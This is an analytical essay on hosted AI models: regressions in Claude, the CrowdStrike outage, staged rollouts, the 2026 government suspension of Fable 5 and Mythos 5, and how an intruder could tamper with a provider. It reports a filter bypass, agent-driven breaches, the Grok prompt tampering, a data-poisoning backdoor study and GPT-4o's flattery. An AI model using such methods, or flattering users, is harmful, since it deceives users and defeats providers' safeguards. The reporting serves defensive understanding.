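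Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did, but their reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at the company immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that its engineers have limited access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not look at the bad answers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the commenter Mike Hearn was surprised to see no sign of unit tests, which check a single piece of code against a known correct result. His criticism seems fair for the sampling bug, which unit tests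 might have exposed, but less so for the routing fault, where each server may have worked as designed.

### What changed in Claude Code in 2026

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 did not affect direct API customers, but Anthropic says they did affect Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents. Agents built with it could therefore have had the same problems.

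Anthropic made the first change deliberately. At the high reasoning setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay, so on 4 March Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, but most never changed the setting back. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April. It had measured the loss of quality correctly but underestimated how much users would mind.

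The change of 26 March was meant to make Claude Code sessions cheaper to resume after more than an hour idle, by deleting the model's old reasoning once when the user returned. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its approach. The repeated deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when they tested the public version. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

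Anthropic added the instruction to be brief on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm. The 3% drop appeared only later, in one of a wider set of evaluations that engineers ran while removing the instructions line by line. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Outside estimates of the damage vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites Dave Kennedy of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks at one firm, so it is hard to compare with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Nolan also cites Veracode, a security company that found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Claude Opus 4.7, 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models,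 and the differences are too small to be evidence of a sudden decline.

Stella Laurenzo's audit is more useful because it follows behaviour over time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads a file, edits it or runs a command. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. That fits the changes Anthropic described, though the audit cannot separate their effects.

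The table counts the days from the start of each release to its repair, or to the first repair if Anthropic fixed one platform or model before another.

| Change | What the provider altered | Did it reach API customers? | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | Only through an alias | 5 |
| Misrouting, August 2025 | Routing | Yes | 30 |
| Stray characters, August 2025 | Chip server settings | Yes | 3 (Opus), 8 (Sonnet 4) |
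| Sampling bug, August 2025 | Inference software | Yes | about 10 |
| Lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | Product default | No | 34 |
| Lost reasoning, March 2026 | Product code | No | 15 |
| Brevity instruction, April 2026 | Product instructions | No | 4 |

The most obvious fault, a chatbot that flattered hundreds of millions of people, was among the quickest to be fixed, while most of the subtler ones lasted for weeks. The table can't include faults that nobody noticed, so the typical time to repair is probably longer than in these cases. Deployers also often get much less information. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which affected three parts of its API. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could equally have meant slow answers or bad ones.

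### How CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers

Installed software can fail in the same way if its maker controls the updates. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs on customers' own computers with access to the core of Windows. The company regularly sends it new detection rules, files of settings that describe suspicious behaviour.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to its Falcon program with 21 input fields, but the program's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). None of the 12 automated test cases revealed the mismatch, because each accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never read that field. The first rules CrowdStrike released, in March and April, also accepted any value there and didn't reveal the mismatch.

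On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a rule for its Falcon security software that required a particular value in the 21st field. That value did not exist, so Falcon read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 values.

Customers could choose to run a version of Falcon one or two releases old, but they could not delay detection rules. CrowdStrike released the faulty rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the rule crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other large organisations.

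CrowdStrike withdrew the rule in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did nothing for those that had already crashed. Staff had to go to these machines and repair them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

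*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours for signs of ransomware attacks, so they had two weeks of data from before the outage. On 19 July they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including health records, medical images and fetal monitoring. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48 hours.

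The scans could not show why a particular service had stopped, but the timing leaves little doubt that the update caused most of the outages. The connections hospitals use to exchange health records failed 128 times on 19 July, after averaging six failures a day over the previous two weeks. The totals are less certain, because the study covered only hospitals that used Epic's records software and the scans could miss systems behind firewalls. Some systems that vanished from the internet may also have kept working inside the hospital. The study did not measure whether patients were harmed.

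### What a rollback cannot undo

When a provider rolls back a faulty update to a hosted model, the next request gets the earlier version, and deployers have no machines of their own to repair. This advantage of central control makes a repeat of the machine-by-machine CrowdStrike clean-up unlikely. But the rollback changes only future answers, and people or programs may already have acted on the faulty ones.

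One ChatGPT user posted a screenshot in which the April 2025 version appeared to say it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Nobody has confirmed the exchange, but someone who did stop taking a medicine on such advice would not be helped by a rollback three days later. Anthropic's April fix to Claude Code likewise did not repair the bad code the tool had written in March 2026. Kennedy told reporters that inexperienced developers might not spot the flaws and could put serious defects into working software.

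A faulty update does more harm when work is automated. A programmer who watches Claude Code will probably notice a bad step and correct it. If software passes each answer to the next task without a person checking it, the error may not show up until several tasks later, as a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed. By then, other records or programs may depend on the wrong answer.

After a faulty update, a deployer must work out which answers were bad, and the provider's incident report may not help much. Suppose a scribe vendor sent 100,000 requests to Sonnet 4 in mid-August 2025. At the average rate, about 800 would have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic's postmortem gives the dates and the percentage, but the vendor could not tell from it which notes to check. Because of the sticky routing, the true number could also have been zero or several thousand. A vendor with no record of each output's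 time and model name would have to recheck every note or none, while one that kept those records could at least narrow the search to the affected dates.

### How much a staged rollout helps

The best way to limit bad answers is a staged rollout. If its first stage reaches a share *s* of users and the provider takes time *T* to detect and withdraw a fault, then

exposure = *s* × *T*

With the same *T*, releasing an update to 1% of recipients first cuts exposure a hundredfold. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of customers' computers and taken the same 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It would probably have needed less time, since nearly every computer that received the rule was bound to crash and a few hundred crashes would have been enough warning.

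Most faults in AI models are rarer than that. If each request has a probability *p* of triggering a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of showing a fault that affects one request in 100,000, a test needs about 300,000 requests, or three divided by the fault rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in use. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of showing this fault, while a service that answers a billion requests a day would produce about 10,000 faulty answers daily.

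A staged rollout can supply the missing requests if the service is large enough. At a billion requests a day, a stage that receives 1% of traffic handles 300,000 requests in about 43 minutes. At a million a day, it needs 30 days, and few providers would wait that long. Little-used models and features are therefore harder to protect. The provider must also be able to recognise the fault when it appears, which may not be possible with a single wrong dosage in a medical note.

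For faults that only users notice, a smaller stage may also lengthen *T*. Suppose a provider investigates after 100 complaints, and one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint. The provider will have given about 100,000 bad answers before it investigates, whether the update went to 1% of users or to all of them. With 1% of users, the complaints take a hundred times as long to arrive. The hundredfold reduction in bad answers applies only to the time that does not depend on complaints, such as the hours engineers need to find the cause and restore the old version.

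Anthropic's routing fault was rather like an accidental 1% stage of a rollout. For 24 days it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the company could not distinguish the resulting complaints from the usual ones. Anthropic corrected the fault six days after the load-balancing change made it much more common. The increase in complaints was not the only reason for the correction, since two other faults had begun by then, but the fault was clearly not caught early while it affected few requests.

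A provider can compare the quality of two versions directly instead of waiting for complaints, but this takes many tests. If an update lowers a model's pass rate on coding tasks from 80% to 77%, the provider needs roughly 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from luck at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, but a test set of a few hundred could easily miss a drop like the one in Claude Code.

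Even a large stage with a long wait fails if the provider measures the wrong thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o, in effect a small first stage, worked as intended but produced a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the model. A stage also cannot expose faults in code that does not run during it. CrowdStrike's mismatch sat unused on customers' computers for months, much like the faulty code behind Google's outage of June 2025. Each company later triggered the fault by sending a change of settings everywhere at once. Changes to settings and instructions therefore need to be released in stages as much as new software does.

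All three companies changed their procedures afterwards. CrowdStrike now releases detection rules to successively larger groups, waiting after each release, and lets customers decide where and when to install them. Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when A/B test results look good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a version first.

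Slower releases also delay improvements. CrowdStrike sent its rules out quickly so that customers could detect new kinds of attack, and in a staged rollout the last customers to receive them stay exposed for longer. An AI provider faces the same trade-off when it fixes a filter that people have learned to bypass. It could reasonably release that fix faster than a change to the model's tone, provided it can also reverse the fix quickly.

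## Who can withdraw a hosted model, and how quickly?

In June 2026 two Anthropic models were withdrawn because there was a way around the filters on one of them. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both were versions of the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. By Friday night no customer could use either model.

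### How the US government stopped Fable 5 within a day

The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also resells its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

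Anthropic kept the models running, and a formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

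The government's reasons came out mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

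Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. When Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, so neither the tests nor her assessment is a neutral check. But the claim about other models is easy to test, and the government's letter contained no technical details that contradict it.

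The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he reserved the right to change that list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed barred. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

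Fable 5 had been unavailable for a little over 18 days, or at least 430 hours. Anthropic's API had 10.8 hours of reported downtime in the 90 days to early September, a period that includes the whole suspension. The company evidently did not count the suspension as downtime, presumably because its other models were still available. A deployer that reads only the availability figure would not learn that a model had been suspended.

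The model returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

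A provider can usually estimate a customer's location from their account, payment method and internet address, but can learn little from these about their citizenship. Anthropic was already using such location controls to keep out foreign adversaries. But American export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so blocking foreign addresses would have missed a French engineer working in Texas.

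The problem is harder still with API customers, because the provider can identify the deployer by its key but can't identify the deployer's users. If a scribe vendor had used Fable 5, Anthropic could not have known which of the doctors dictating notes were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that the duty might extend to internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passes data to the model. To serve only Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from its customers and from their customers.

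The letter of 26 June avoided this difficulty by approving whole organisations together with their foreign employees. A provider can check an account against a list of companies within minutes. If an order restricts access by a trait the provider cannot check, the provider will probably withdraw the model from all users, at least until someone builds a way to check it.

### What customers could still use

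All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8. A deployer that had switched to Fable 5 on launch day could return to whatever it had used before. Few deployers could have finished testing the new model in three days, and fewer still would have dismantled their old setups. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but hardly any of them can have come to depend on it.

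Some deployers were more exposed because their software adopts the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their model names, aliases and routing rules for anything that still points to a suspended model. The firm also cautions that switching to Opus 4.8 may need its own review, since a company may have promised customers that it would handle data in a particular way or validated its product with only one model.

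The organisations using Mythos 5 had no equivalent to fall back on, because older models could not do the same work. They could therefore take less comfort from the model having launched only three days earlier. Axios reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

### How long the Pentagon needed to leave Claude

A government can also withdraw a model by forbidding its own agencies to use it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

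On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the military to exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

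Civilian agencies acted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that same day, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, suspended access on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services also disabled Claude. Its staff were told on 2 March to look for alternatives and to identify what depended on Claude, which an organisation would normally want to know before giving up a supplier.

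The Pentagon took far longer to remove Anthropic's products. In early March its chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to do so. On 11 September, after that deadline had passed, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work would move off Anthropic by October. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which cites the BBC. The Korean report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

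The move therefore took more than seven months, even though the customer had a vast budget and several other AI companies were eager to replace Anthropic. A court injunction suspended part of the ban from March onwards, so some of the delay may have been legal rather than technical. Even so, it gives a rough idea of how disruptive an order like that of 12 June might have been if it had applied to a model in its second year of use.

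The dispute was also about who could switch the model off. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the military tests before use, and after that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon therefore had more protection from its provider than an ordinary API customer has, but it still lost the model because its own leadership withdrew it.

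### Where the Pentagon case stands

Anthropic challenged two government designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the one made under an older military procurement law, holding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper hearing. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other, made under a broader 2018 law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

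The appeals judges split two to one over what it means to "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law covers any supplier who limits what its product can do, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". On this view, a customer with an unchangeable copy still depends on the supplier for the next version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

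The majority also accepted that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it. A supplier's other customers would then have no warning either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three rulings of this kind since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the designation remains in force meanwhile.

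### When a provider drops a customer or a country

Providers also cut customers off for their own reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling directly to Windsurf, a company whose programming tool ran largely on Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said publicly that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but it could no longer offer the models to its free users. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained direct access in July under a different owner.

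Windsurf lost its main supplier because of who might acquire it, and Anthropic named no rule that Windsurf had broken. A deployer's engineers can neither predict nor prevent this kind of withdrawal.

A provider can cut off a whole region in the same way. In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, which was not on its list of supported countries, that it would block their API traffic from 9 July, giving them about two weeks. Chinese AI companies immediately offered them discounts to switch, and some businesses could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The block was easier to carry out than the June 2026 order because it was based on location, so OpenAI did not have to cut off anyone else.

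### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o twice

Providers most often withdraw a model because it is old. Every model they keep running takes up chips and engineers' time, even if few people still use it.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o's flattery that April, but many people were attached to the model's manner or had built their routines around it. Their protests led Sam Altman to promise by the next day that paying subscribers would get it back. He later said that users would get plenty of notice before any final removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

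Developers were less affected than ChatGPT users. GPT-4o stayed available through the API in August 2025, and its dated snapshots remained there after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February. OpenAI withdrew only the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API that month, with about three months' notice. Pinning a version helps a deployer only until the provider retires that snapshot.

### What notice customers got and what contracts promise

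| Withdrawal | Who decided | Notice to users | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | A few hours at most | Older Claude models |
| Claude at civilian agencies, February 2026 | US president | Hours to days | Other providers |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | US president and Hegseth | About six months | Other providers |
| Claude at Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Under five days | Other hosts of Claude |
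| OpenAI's API in China, July 2024 | OpenAI | About two weeks | Chinese models, Microsoft for some |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Newer models |
| "chatgpt-4o-latest", February 2026 | OpenAI | About three months | Dated snapshots, newer models |

Only the Pentagon and the users of the alias had more than a month, and the Pentagon needed longer than it got. Two weeks may be enough to change a model name in a chatbot, but it is unlikely to be enough for a hospital supplier that must retest every type of note and get its customers' approval.

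Contracts offer customers some protection against a provider's commercial decisions but very little against a government's. Anthropic's standard 2025 commercial terms required it to give 30 days' notice before ending an agreement without cause, and its retirement policy promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The commercial terms also let it suspend service immediately if the law prohibited that service, which would cover an order like the one of 12 June. Notice periods also do little to protect customers from losing capacity while the contract is still running, as Windsurf did.

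A deployer is still bound by its own promises even if its provider has a legal excuse. A scribe vendor that has guaranteed its hospitals a working product may still owe them a credit or refund unless its own contract has a similar exception.

### Is fast withdrawal a safety measure?

The provider of a hosted model can shut down every copy within hours if the model turns out to help criminals attack power grids or banks, which nobody can do with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A rule that guaranteed all customers six months' notice would also let attackers keep using the model for those six months, so some people will have to lose service without warning when the most dangerous faults are found.

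Whether a particular withdrawal does more good than harm depends on a comparison that can be written roughly as

*r* × (1 − *s*) > *n* × *c*

Here *r* is the expected harm per day from misuse of the model, and *s* is the share of that harm attackers could do anyway with other tools. *n* is the number of people and organisations that depend on the model, and *c* is what each of them loses per day. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but they help to show where the disagreement over Fable 5 lies.

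Both sides could agree that *n* × *c* was fairly small three days after launch, but they disagreed about *s*. Anthropic's tests suggest that *s* was close to 1 for the technique in Amazon's report, because much weaker models could do the same. If so, the shutdown prevented almost nothing. The government could reply that the particular vulnerabilities mattered less than the broken safeguard. If one simple request got past the filters, another might reach abilities that only Mythos had, and for those *s* would be near zero. That worry was reasonable on the first evening, but nobody has shown that this was possible. Anthropic writes that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre later judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

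Anthropic was also partly responsible for the alarm, because it had described the first Mythos model as too dangerous for broad release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company calls its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

The shutdown also weakened the defences of organisations that used Mythos 5 to find holes in their systems before attackers did, and for them this was part of *c*. A narrower measure might have avoided much of the harm. While Anthropic trained the filter that eventually resolved the problem, it could perhaps have sent every security-related request to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 available for letters, translations and medical notes. Officials had some reason to distrust that plan, because researchers had just got past a filter and because it is hard to tell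 an attacker's request from ordinary debugging. These reasons might justify a few days without the model, but they are a weaker argument for an 18-day shutdown.

Anthropic does not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order had instead created a de facto licensing system. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government soon used its influence on OpenAI too, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request came before general release, when no deployer yet depended on the model.

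These safety arguments do not apply when a provider retires a model only to save money. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for a few more months in August 2025, as it did after the protests, and the longer notice would have used some computing capacity.

Objections cause the least disruption when they are raised before launch, and Anthropic has since promised the US government more extensive early access to its models and their safeguards. Early access alone may not prevent a repeat. Anthropic says it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government in the weeks before release, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the launch date and did not object.

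## What could someone who compromised a provider change?

Anyone who controls a provider's systems, including an intruder or a rogue employee, can change a model for all its customers at once. The effect on customers depends mainly on whether the attacker only copies material or also alters it.

Tampering means altering something that shapes the model's answers, and it can affect every deployer whose requests pass through the altered part. Theft leaves the provider's own copy of the model unchanged. Someone who steals the weights can run a private copy without the provider's filters, and someone who steals customer records can sell or publish them, but a doctor whose AI scribe uses the provider's model would get the same notes as before.

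In security, "integrity" means protection against tampering. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) defines AI integrity as ensuring that nobody can make secret or unauthorised edits to a model's weights, its training data or the systems that train it. For a hosted model, the definition should also cover the provider's instructions, routing and inference software, because these also shape the model's answers.

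### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's security. According to Chowdhary (2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*), the agents exploited sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

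Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The most detailed account of Anthropic's side is 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post. Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, so the 12 hours it says the breach took presumably cover only the route that worked. The systems it entered held business contact details of some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

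Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

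On either account, Cathedral read information but changed nothing that customers use. Leaked information can still help someone else get further. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had used its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the outsiders guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew from an earlier hack of the AI contractor Mercor. The hackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. Neither outlet describes any change to the Mythos model.

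### Where an intruder could change the answers

An attacker's earliest opportunity to change a model is through its training data. Providers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish, so the attacker may not need to break in. Anything the model learns from planted text ends up in its weights and reaches every deployer that uses the model. Several providers may also collect the same page, so the same planted text could cause failures across companies. Providers can look for suspicious documents before training, but deployers hardly ever see the data.

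An intruder could also alter or replace the finished weights. This would affect everyone using that model on the provider's servers, including deployers that have pinned a snapshot, because the snapshot's name would stay the same. Copies already held by another cloud company might not be affected. The provider could detect the change by comparing the file with a record of the approved version, but a deployer could only test the model's answers.

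Provider-side instructions are much easier to change, because they are ordinary text and changing them requires no training. A change to a chatbot's instructions reaches all its users within minutes but normally does not affect deployers that call the API directly. Employees who can read the instructions might notice the change, and so might users if the chatbot starts to behave oddly.

Routing is the layer best suited to an attack on a single customer. An intruder could send every customer's requests to a different model, or only those from one account. If only one account were targeted, no other customer would have reason to complain, so the victim's problems would look like bad luck. The provider's logs should show where the requests went, unless the intruder can edit them. Anthropic took weeks to notice its accidental misrouting of August 2025, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

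An attacker who altered the inference software could change which words the model picks or rewrite its answers afterwards. The change would affect as many requests as an accidental fault on the same machines, and checking the model's weights would not reveal it. The provider's engineers are the most likely to notice, but even an accidental fault can be hard for them to trace, as Anthropic's 2025 sampling bug was.

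### What happened to Grok in May 2025

In the clearest public case of tampering, someone changed the instructions of the bot that answers people on X as Grok, at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025. In a statement that IT-Online quotes, xAI said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that for several hours the bot brought up a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and that users noticed.

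xAI already required a review of such changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not name the person, Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Afterwards xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's instructions.

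The change affected the bot on X, and none of these reports mentions any effect on deployers that use Grok through the API. Users noticed it within hours because the bot kept raising the same subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction that altered only answers about one medicine or one election candidate would have produced far fewer strange replies and might have lasted much longer.

### Has anyone altered a provider's weights?

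There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone maliciously altering a major provider's weights while the model was in service. The Grok change affected instructions, and Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's weights. The Record reports that an AI agent OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people download open-weight models, but breaking into a download site is different from tampering with a hosted model.

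The lack of known cases is modest reassurance at best, because an intruder who altered weights would try to avoid causing a visible incident, and providers explain the cause of only a small share of the incidents they announce. However, weights are among the things providers guard most closely, and the known intruders did not get close to them. With no cases to study, researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models to learn how hard it is and whether anyone can find them.

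### What 250 documents can do

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much planted text it takes to create one. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

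The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was to write after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a score of how unpredictable it is, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeably garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

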